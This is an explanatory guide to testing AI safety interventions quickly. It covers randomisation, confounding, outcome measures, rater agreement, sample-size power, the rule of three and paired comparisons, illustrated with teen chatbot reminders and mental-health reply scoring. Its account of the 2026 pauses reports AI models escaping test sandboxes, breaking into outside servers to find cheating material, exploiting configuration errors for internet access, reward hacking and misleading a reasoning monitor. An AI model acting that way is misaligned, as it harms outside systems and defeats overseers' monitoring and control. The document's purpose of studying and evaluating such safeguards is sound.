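# Testing AI safety interventions when results are needed quickly

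## What is being tested, and why results are wanted quickly

A safety intervention is a change intended to reduce a specific harm from AI. The change can be to a model, to a product that uses the model, or to the way people use that product. The harm might be a chatbot giving a teenager instructions for self-injury, or an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions on a computer by itself) breaking into a system nobody asked it to access. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, regularly add interventions against both.

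Medicine and the social sciences have long had methods for testing whether a change like this works. The researcher picks an outcome measure, meaning the quantity to count, compares cases with and without the change, and asks whether luck could explain the difference. A drug trial can take years, but an AI developer often has only weeks because a release date is near, a regulator is waiting for an answer, or a recent accident needs a prompt response.

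### Three places to intervene

Take an invented company that runs a chatbot for teenagers and finds that many of them are still talking to it after midnight.

The company could change the model itself through safety training, which is extra training that rewards the behaviour the developer wants, in this case winding down a late conversation. For example, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained Astra, a model it was then preparing for release, to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. A developer can randomise the training by starting several runs from the same saved copy of the model and drawing lots for which of them get the safety training. Runs of large models are expensive, so there will seldom be many. A developer with one trained copy and one untrained copy can still draw the test questions at random, but the result then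 applies only to those two copies, because another run of the same training might have come out differently.

A developer could also leave the model alone and change the system around it, by adding a filter or an instruction. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks some of it. An added instruction is text that the company puts in front of every conversation ("after midnight, encourage the user to go to bed"). Anthropic uses both. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the surroundings ("You do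 not have internet access"). Changes like these are easy to randomise, because a developer can switch the filter or the instruction on or off separately for each conversation or each run of a test task, and can have thousands of runs.

Finally, the company could change what users see on the screen, such as by adding a reminder to take a break or an alert to a parent. OpenAI launched a teenage version of its chatbot in August 2026, and *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that parents with linked accounts can set "quiet hours" and receive notifications in limited high-risk situations. It is natural to randomise such features by account. Researchers have to randomise by household if parent and child both see the change, and may have to randomise by school if pupils tell each other about it. The unit of assignment is the account, household or school that gets or does not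 get the intervention as a whole.

OpenAI assigns users to its teenage version by age, not at random. It automatically includes anyone who says they are under 18 or whom its software estimates to be. It could still randomise a single feature among teenagers, which would be useful because the version includes several: parental notifications, restrictions on sexual and romantic chat, and a different way of helping with homework. If teenagers fared better after the launch, that alone would not show which feature had helped.

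(The borders between the kinds are a matter of convenience. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company separates the alignment of the model, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, from the sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring around it, which is much the same line.)

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the invented company chooses a break reminder. It has 10,000 teenage accounts, and its outcome measure is the share of accounts still chatting after midnight in a given week. To know the reminder's effect, the company would need to know what the same teenagers would have done that week without it. Nobody can observe that, so the company estimates it from a comparison arm, a group that doesn't get the reminder.

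The company puts the reminder in the settings menu, where families can switch it on, and 4,000 do. In that group, 10.5% of accounts are used to chat past midnight, compared with 18.3% of the 6,000 accounts with the reminder left off. That looks like a drop of nearly eight percentage points.

Because the example is invented, we can state its hidden facts. Some of these teenagers live in families with a bedtime rule, and the reminder lowers late-night chatting by exactly two points in every kind of family.

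| Family | Accounts | Chat past midnight without reminder | Chat past midnight with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bedtime rule | 4,000 | 10% | 8% |
| Has no bedtime rule | 6,000 | 20% | 18% |

Families with a bedtime rule are also more likely to look in the settings menu. Suppose 3,000 of them switch the reminder on, and only 1,000 of the others do. The group with the reminder then averages (3,000 × 8% + 1,000 × 18%) ÷ 4,000 = 10.5%, and the group without it averages (1,000 × 10% + 5,000 × 20%) ÷ 6,000 = 18.3%, which are the company's figures. Two points of the gap come from the reminder and nearly six from the bedtime rule. This is called confounding, in which the compared groups differ in some way, other than the intervention, that also affects the outcome.

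If the company instead gives the reminder to 5,000 accounts chosen at random, each arm gets about 2,000 teenagers with a bedtime rule and 3,000 without. The rates come out near 14% and 16%, so the gap is the true two points, plus or minus chance variation. The company doesn't need to know that bedtime rules exist, because the main advantage of a randomised comparison is that it balances, on average, even the differences nobody thought to record.

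A non-randomised assessment, in which something other than a lottery decides who gets the intervention, can also give the correct result. If the company had asked about bedtime rules, it could have compared families with the same rules within each row of the table and found a two-point difference both times. But it would have had to think of the question first, and families would have had to answer it truthfully.

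Once someone has written up the result, the company can post it the same day as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before other researchers have reviewed it. Some preprints are never reviewed. The company can also send the paper to a journal or conference for peer review, where researchers in the field read it, raise objections and recommend whether to publish it. Many authors do both. A reviewer who saw the eight-point version would ideally ask who had switched the reminder on, but reviewers may not always catch such problems.

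### Where the hurry comes from

Peer review takes longer than a model usually stays in the lead. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, takes papers in May and announces its decisions in September, roughly four months later. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 ability tests into a single index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top spot on that index, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Before them, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error, and it notes that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the stays. Even so, a paper submitted in May about that month's best model will probably come out after another model has overtaken it. A developer that spends one more week on testing loses about a seventh of a typical stay at the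 top.

AI companies can develop new models faster than outsiders see. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026. A safeguard that passed its test on the July model would have had to work on two newer models by the end of October. METR also estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can only partly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October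 2026* (2026).

Laws also set deadlines. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Operators had to ship that reminder by then, whether or not anyone had shown that it helps. SB 53, which took effect the same day, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

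And then there are accidents, of which the summer of 2026 had several.

### The pauses of 2026, and the evidence for ending them

In July, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would let them cheat. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, also in hacking tests, had got into real computer systems. Their test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

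Both companies stopped part of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point and restarted on August 28. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By August 31 most of this training was running again, though some environments were still waiting for human review.

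So within weeks each company had to judge whether its new safeguards were good enough, with rivals close behind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view and added that there was no assurance the laboratories would take that time, which would depend partly on market pressure.

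When OpenAI resumed, it published figures on September 1. In its jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. The company had also built "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT‑5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

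Those large differences are good news about Astra, but Astra and GPT‑5.6 Sol differ in much besides their safety training, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from any one safeguard. The honeypot tests also ran without the production safeguards, so they don't measure how well the filters and monitors work. OpenAI said only that it believed, from retrospective testing, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the July break-in. The run that OpenAI restarted in August was for future versions of Astra, while the published percentages are for the existing model. OpenAI reported that new safety and security requirements were in place for that run.

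Anthropic came closer to a with-and-without comparison when it tested the effect of flawed training environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn the reward, then put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before that training did not behave nearly as badly. Because both versions started from the same model, the flawed training is by far the most likely cause of the difference, at least in simulation. The result is a good argument for cleaning up training environments, which Anthropic had been doing since the spring, but it doesn't measure the effect of the new blocking classifier.

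In a later assessment, after most of the training had resumed, Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole scene as a simulation.

The cycle began again at OpenAI in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and the company stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of the hardened environments and in some cases succeeded, escaping sandboxes and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI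 fixed the flaws they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified the fixes.

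Attacks of this kind suit a short deadline because one successful escape proves there is a flaw, with no need for a comparison arm. A failed attempt proves much less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that most safety claims require showing that something will not happen, even when an adversary tries to cause it, and that the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and irreversible. On that view, the cases where a company is in the greatest hurry may also need the most testing.

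### Two ways of being wrong

A company that decides in weeks can release an intervention that is useless or harmful. Even a useless intervention can use computing resources and interrupt users. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing that runs the models) being monitored, and it warns users that its checks will sometimes halt legitimate work. Harm can be hard to foresee. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments, it had to adapt the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor. Teenagers who tire of the invented company's reminder might move to another chatbot that has no reminder and fewer filters.

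The other mistake is to withhold something that works. If the company holds the reminder back until it has a better test, chats run past midnight on 16% of its accounts instead of 14%, which is 200 more teenagers every week.

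## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

The claim about those 200 teenagers is precise because the company knows which accounts it is counting, in which week, and what it is comparing them with. Claims about safety interventions often start out much looser. Suppose the company also retrains its model to respond better when a teenager brings up self-harm, and someone on the team writes, "The new model is safer for teenagers in distress." No test could prove this wrong, because "safer" could mean safer than last month's model or safer than no chatbot at all, and could refer to kinder replies or to fewer injuries.

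The company can make the sentence testable by settling six things before it looks at any results.

| What to settle | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.1, with its usual filter and instructions |
| Users or prompts | Conversations in which a teenager mentions self-harm |
| Compared with what | The same version without the new training |
| Outcome | Share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, judged by a written scoring guide |
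| Period | The four weeks after release |
| Smallest effect worth having | A fall of one percentage point |

If the company expects a rate of 4% without the training, the claim becomes: "Among conversations in which teenagers mention self-harm to version 2.1, the new training will cut the share with a harmful reply from about 4% to 3% or lower in the four weeks after release." This claim is worth testing because it could turn out to be false.

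The claim should state the smallest effect worth having. Without it, a fall from 4.00% to 3.98% could count as success, because a test with enough conversations can detect a change that small. The company should set this minimum by considering how much money the training costs, how much delay it causes and how much it annoys users. It will also need the minimum to work out how many conversations to test.

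A company that chooses its claim after seeing the results can pick whichever outcome or week happened to look best. It can guard against this by publishing a dated statement of the claim and the planned analysis beforehand, which researchers call pre-registration.

If the deadline leaves no time for four weeks of live use, the company can score replies to a few hundred written prompts instead. The claim then has to be about those prompts rather than about teenagers.

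### From a reply to an injury

The company wants fewer injuries, but it counts harmful replies because they are easy to count. The number of harmful replies is a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the harm that matters. The company hopes that a better reply will change what the teenager believes or does, and that this change will prevent an injury.

A safe reply doesn't always help the person who receives it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had scored chatbot replies. One said a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. A flat refusal has the same problem. It scores well because it contains nothing harmful, but Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compare it to a therapist walking out of the room. They cite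 research linking abrupt endings in psychotherapy to worse outcomes, but accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

Behaviour can also be a poor guide to injury. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, note that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while people with very disordered thoughts may be no danger to anyone. If alarming messages become rarer after an intervention, users may be feeling better, or they may have stopped telling the chatbot how they feel.

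A developer with six weeks could not detect a change in the number of injuries if they were recorded as rarely as psychosis worsened by chatbot use. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) came close to counting such injuries. It searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. That is 0.013% in more than three years, and it includes only cases where a clinician recorded the chatbot use.

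A quick test could measure effects that fall between the reply and the injury. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how much they want to keep chatting. They also suggest finding out afterwards how people slept. These answers are available within a day. They are still proxies, but they are one step closer to the injury than a score for the reply.

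### Harm that builds up over a conversation

In an April 2026 article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate whole dialogues, and report when the first worrying reply appears and whether the model recovers. They support this with examples rather than an experiment. They write that most safety tests grade a single reply and newer ones tend to stop at five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. One of their examples is a 16-year-old who died by suicide after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health.

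Simple arithmetic gives their argument some support. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful, however long the conversation has lasted. A test with five replies will then contain a harmful one about 2.5% of the time, while a conversation with 200 replies will contain at least one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This is why the company states its claim in terms of conversations rather than replies.

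The rate may also climb as the conversation goes on. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of good replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version held steady. According to 404 Media, the 2026 preprint *"AI Psychosis" in Context* tested models on the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a conversation with someone who believes that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest of the models tested. A developer can run scripted conversations of this length overnight.

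Morrin and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of text is enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. They are probably right, but transcripts can still be informative. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten AI models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, and 108 early-career clinicians watched the full recordings. The models marked more symptoms as impossible to assess, but the best two matched an expert panel on 72% of items, better than most of the clinicians did. However, psychiatric interviews are designed to bring symptoms out, so a transcript of a late-night chat about homework would probably reveal less. Transcripts are good evidence about what a model does, but researchers need to ask users directly before making claims about how those users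 are doing.

### Scoring the replies

To decide which replies are harmful, researchers usually write a rubric that defines each score and gives examples, then have people or another AI model apply it.

Experts with the same rubric can still disagree badly. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists 360 replies from four models to invented mental-health prompts. After a 90-minute practice session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

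Intraclass correlation = variation between replies ÷ (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.40 as poor. Some of the largest disagreements were over replies about hallucinations and suicide, and the smallest were over replies about attention disorders.

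The lowest value was for "boundaries", or how clearly the model explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because the replies didn't remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice would not have helped, since the psychiatrists understood the rubric but wanted different things from the chatbot. They also say other panels need to repeat the study, which had only three raters.

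Some of this disagreement matters little when the aim is to compare two arms. Suppose a strict rater calls 30% of the old model's replies harmful and 20% of the new model's, while a lenient rater calls 12% and 8% harmful. They disagree about how common harmful replies are, but both find that the rate fell by one third. The company should therefore have each rater score both arms. This doesn't help with a rater who gives nearly everything a 2, because that rater's scores can hardly differ between arms. Splitting the contested quality into plain questions may work better. Both psychiatrists could agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, and readers could then decide how much that matters.

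Many reports give only the percentage of cases on which raters agreed, which can look better than it is. If two raters each call 90% of replies harmless at random, without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raters who agree on 91% of those replies have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

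Raters should not know which arm a reply came from, since people who hope the new training works may rate its replies more favourably. The company can hide the models' names, as Jafari and colleagues did, and shuffle the two arms' replies together. Raters might still recognise the new model if its replies always end with a helpline number, for example, so it's worth asking them afterwards to guess the arm. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

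When there are thousands of replies to score in only a few days, the practical choice is a model grader, an AI model that applies the rubric. Graders can be too lenient. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which three models all rated possible replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better than trained mental health professionals usually do on the same test, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as untrained school staff. These are old models, but a developer should still check its own grader by having people score a random sample of replies from each arm. Leniency towards one arm is a bigger problem than leniency towards both, and it might happen if training has taught the model being tested to use phrases that the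 grader scores highly.

### Counting the side effects

A model that refuses to answer anything will never give a harmful reply. The claim therefore needs a second outcome that would get worse if the model became too cautious, and a limit on how much worse it may get. The company might accept a rise of up to one percentage point in the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The harmless requests, such as a pupil's question about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*, should resemble the harmful ones. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and paired each with a control prompt of similar length, structure and content but no symptoms. A model that had started treating ordinary prompts as signs of illness would do worse on the controls.

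OpenAI ran a looser check in 2026 when it gave ChatGPT short notes about worrying things a user had said in earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but most of them have nothing to do with self-harm, so a few needless refusals to pupils studying Shakespeare would barely affect the result.

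### Relative and absolute effects

Suppose an intervention cuts the share of conversations with a harmful reply from 0.10% to 0.05%. The relative effect is a 50% fall. The absolute effect is a fall of 0.05 percentage points, so the intervention prevents a harmful reply in one of every 2,000 conversations. A fall from 40% to 20% is also 50% in relative terms, but it prevents a harmful reply in one of every five conversations.

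Reporting the absolute effect is as honest as reporting the relative effect. An absolute change of five in 10,000 is large for a product with a billion conversations, while the relative effect often carries over better to a group with a different starting rate. Readers need the rates before and after the intervention so they can calculate both.

A percentage improvement is hard to interpret without the starting rate. In 2026, OpenAI announced that "safe-response performance" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but it didn't publish the starting rate. The change could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and some readers will take it to mean 50 percentage points.

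### OpenAI's 65 to 80%

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that an update to GPT-5, released on October 3, had reduced "responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". The post says that more than 170 mental health experts had worked with the company. OpenAI published three kinds of measurement, and the 65-80% figure comes from the one for which it named no scorer, so the post doesn't show that the experts measured the reduction.

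| Subject of the conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

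The 65 to 80% is an estimate from real conversations on these three subjects. OpenAI counted a reply as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's own written guides. It didn't give the rates before and after, or say whether people or software scored the replies. The estimate for suicide and self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI was adding other safeguards, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

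Conversations with users in crisis are hard to identify. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 are in a crisis, and software detects 6 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 16 people, 10 of whom are fine. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote. Because of these false flags, an unknown part of the improvement may concern replies to people who were never in danger.

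The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on conversations chosen to be difficult. Theirs is the most convincing of the three measurements, because qualified people made the judgements and OpenAI gave the number of replies, and it is also the least flattering. OpenAI didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI called "fair". OpenAI didn't publish the share of replies they found desirable, which is needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they found half the replies desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they found 80% desirable. These figures can't be compared with the much lower ones from Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists rated each reply on a five-point scale instead of answering yes or no.

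The automated tests showed the largest differences, but there are good reasons to discount them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the August model was bound to score low, and the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary conversations. OpenAI also used its written guides to train the new model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model learned what OpenAI taught it. The addendum reports a side effect, a slight rise in made-up answers on a test of factual questions (from 49% to 52%), but does not report how often the new model refused needlessly.

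We can't tell from this how many people the update helped. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* mentions 800 million weekly users, which would make that 1.2 million people. If 10% of them had been getting an undesired reply each week, a 65% fall would spare 78,000 people such a reply each week, but if only 1% had, it would spare 7,800. OpenAI also did not report whether anyone who got a better reply felt better, called a helpline or stayed safe.

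Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, had already warned about relying on disclosures like this because AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them (quoted in Raicu). According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, clinicians interviewed by The New York Times thought that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, and that OpenAI might therefore be understating the risk. OpenAI's much smaller figure of 0.07% is compatible with theirs because it is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The excerpt also reports that experts agree GPT-5 is safer.

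Amandeep Jutla, who worked on the study by Shen and colleagues, told The Washington Times (2026) that his team had found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, despite OpenAI's claims about improved safety. The team hid the model names from its clinicians, which is a strength of the study. But it collected the replies on August 28 and 29, 2025, five weeks before the update, so the result applies to the model OpenAI used as its starting point. With 79 psychotic prompts per model, the test could also have missed a modest difference.

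Michael D'Rosario of the Australian think tank Per Capita welcomed the improvement but objected to the choice of outcomes. He wrote that all three subjects concern the user's own mental distress, and that OpenAI measured nothing about users in danger from other people, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner who can read the chat history.

OpenAI had already addressed some of these points in its post. It warned that its estimates of how common such conversations are might "change materially" and that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. The 2026 update dealt with risk that builds up within and across conversations, and added tests for users who might harm others. None of the figures cover D'Rosario's example of a user with a violent partner, because that user is at risk from someone else.

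## Working out how much testing is enough

The company claims that its new training will cut harmful conversations from about 4% to 3%. Before it collects any data, it should work out how many conversations it needs to test. If it tests too few, it will probably miss a real one-point fall and may drop training that works. Any effect it does find is also likely to look bigger than it is.

### How many cases each arm needs

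The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If the two arms contain different cases, each arm needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each arm, p₁ is the failure rate without the intervention and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two arms.

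| Fall the test should detect | Cases in each arm |
|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 350 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% to 3.5% | 22,700 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 |

So the company needs about 5,300 conversations with the new training and 5,300 without it. If it also wanted to detect a fall of half a point, it would need roughly four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. It should set the number in advance, since a team that keeps checking and stops when the results look good will announce false successes more than 5% of the time.

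Rare harms need very large tests because most of the information comes from the failures. When failures are rare, detecting a halving takes about 70 of them in total, and the rarer they are, the longer they take to collect. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, 2,300 cases per arm produce about 46 failures in one arm and 23 in the other. If it falls from 0.02% to 0.01%, getting similar counts (about 47 and 24) takes 235,000 cases per arm.

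Many public tests are too small to reliably detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used sets of test prompts to detect a fall of this size, and none reached 80%. The two most cited collections of harmful requests, AdvBench with 520 prompts and HarmBench with 400, had power of 23% and 19%.

A team with a deadline often has to start from the number of cases it has time to run and work out how small an effect they can detect. With 300 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 4%, the company could reliably detect only a fall to below 1%, so it knows in advance that this test can't settle its claim. It could instead choose harder prompts, on which the model fails more often. A fall from 40% to 30% is the same 25% relative reduction as a fall from 4% to 3%, but detecting it takes 350 prompts per arm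 instead of 5,300. The claim would then cover only those harder prompts.

### When nothing goes wrong

When a test of n prompts finds no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, zero failures in 300 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1%. The rule comes from the fact that a model that fails on a share p of prompts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n of them without failing. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%.

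This rule helps interpret Astra's result in OpenAI's honeypot tests, where it never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Zero attacks in 30 tests would put the upper bound on its attack rate near 10%, and zero in 300 would put it near 1%.

One failure greatly increases the number of cases a team needs to test. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper about software that repairs industrial images, lists the exact number of cases needed to show that a failure rate is no higher than 5%: 59 with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three. A team that expects one or two failures should plan for 93 or 124 cases from the start. If it plans for 59, sees a failure and then adds 34 more, it has given itself two chances to pass.

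### How far a clean test should change your mind

The rule of three gives the failure rates that are implausible after a test with no failures. Kaur asks how much more confident that result should make us that the model is safe, which a likelihood ratio measures.

Suppose a model has a harm rate of either 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. The first kind of model gets through n prompts without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the second with probability 0.995ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean test. In general, for a high rate p and an acceptable rate that is a fraction r of it:

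Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

To update a belief, multiply the odds that the model is the riskier kind by Λ. If the odds were even and Λ is 0.1, they become 1 to 10. Turning the formula around gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring Λ down to a chosen value τ:

n = ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]

Kaur works this out for several standards of evidence, setting the acceptable rate at half the high rate. The second row of the table is the rule of three again and does not depend on the acceptable rate.

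| What a clean test should achieve | Prompts if the high rate is 1% | Prompts if the high rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is the riskier kind | 138 | 1,386 |
| Leave the riskier kind less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts, then, are enough for a strong conclusion about a harm rate of 1%, but they provide very little evidence about a rate of 0.1%. A model that causes harm on one prompt in 1,000 would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and one with half that rate would pass 77% of the time. The ratio of those two probabilities is 0.77, so someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be the riskier kind should lower that to 44% after it passes. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, which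 is still weak evidence.

Zero failures is the strongest evidence of safety those 520 prompts can provide, so Kaur calls the limit an "evidential ceiling". If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, even a perfect score can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, because the rates of the most catastrophic harms are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If one is that rare, developers will need evidence other than more prompts.

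The calculation assumes that the prompts are approximately independent trials, each with the same chance of producing a failure. A human attacker who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run only one trial by Kaur's count, but that trial can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Reaching the same ratio with independent prompts would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Human attackers are therefore attractive to a developer short of time, although Kaur made up the percentages for illustration. A real developer would have to measure the 90% by testing its attackers on a model known to have the flaw, and would also need a rough estimate of the 10%.

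### Giving both versions the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for almost any model and others are easy. If each arm of a test gets different prompts, one arm may do better because its prompts were easier. A developer can avoid this by running every prompt in both arms and comparing the results prompt by prompt, which is called pairing.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 prompts through its chatbot with and without an added instruction.

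| | Fails with the instruction | Passes with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Passes without it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The failure rate fell by two points, from 10% to 8%. The standard error says how far a result like this would typically move if the company repeated the test with new prompts, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. If the company ignores the pairing, the standard error is:

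√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 1,000] = 1.28 percentage points

The interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the instruction might have done nothing. With pairing, only the 40 prompts whose result changed count. Call the 30 that improved b, the 10 that got worse c, and the number of prompts n:

√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √39.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.63 percentage points

The interval now runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the instruction almost certainly helped. The company got this precision without running any extra prompts, by keeping track of which answer belonged to which prompt.

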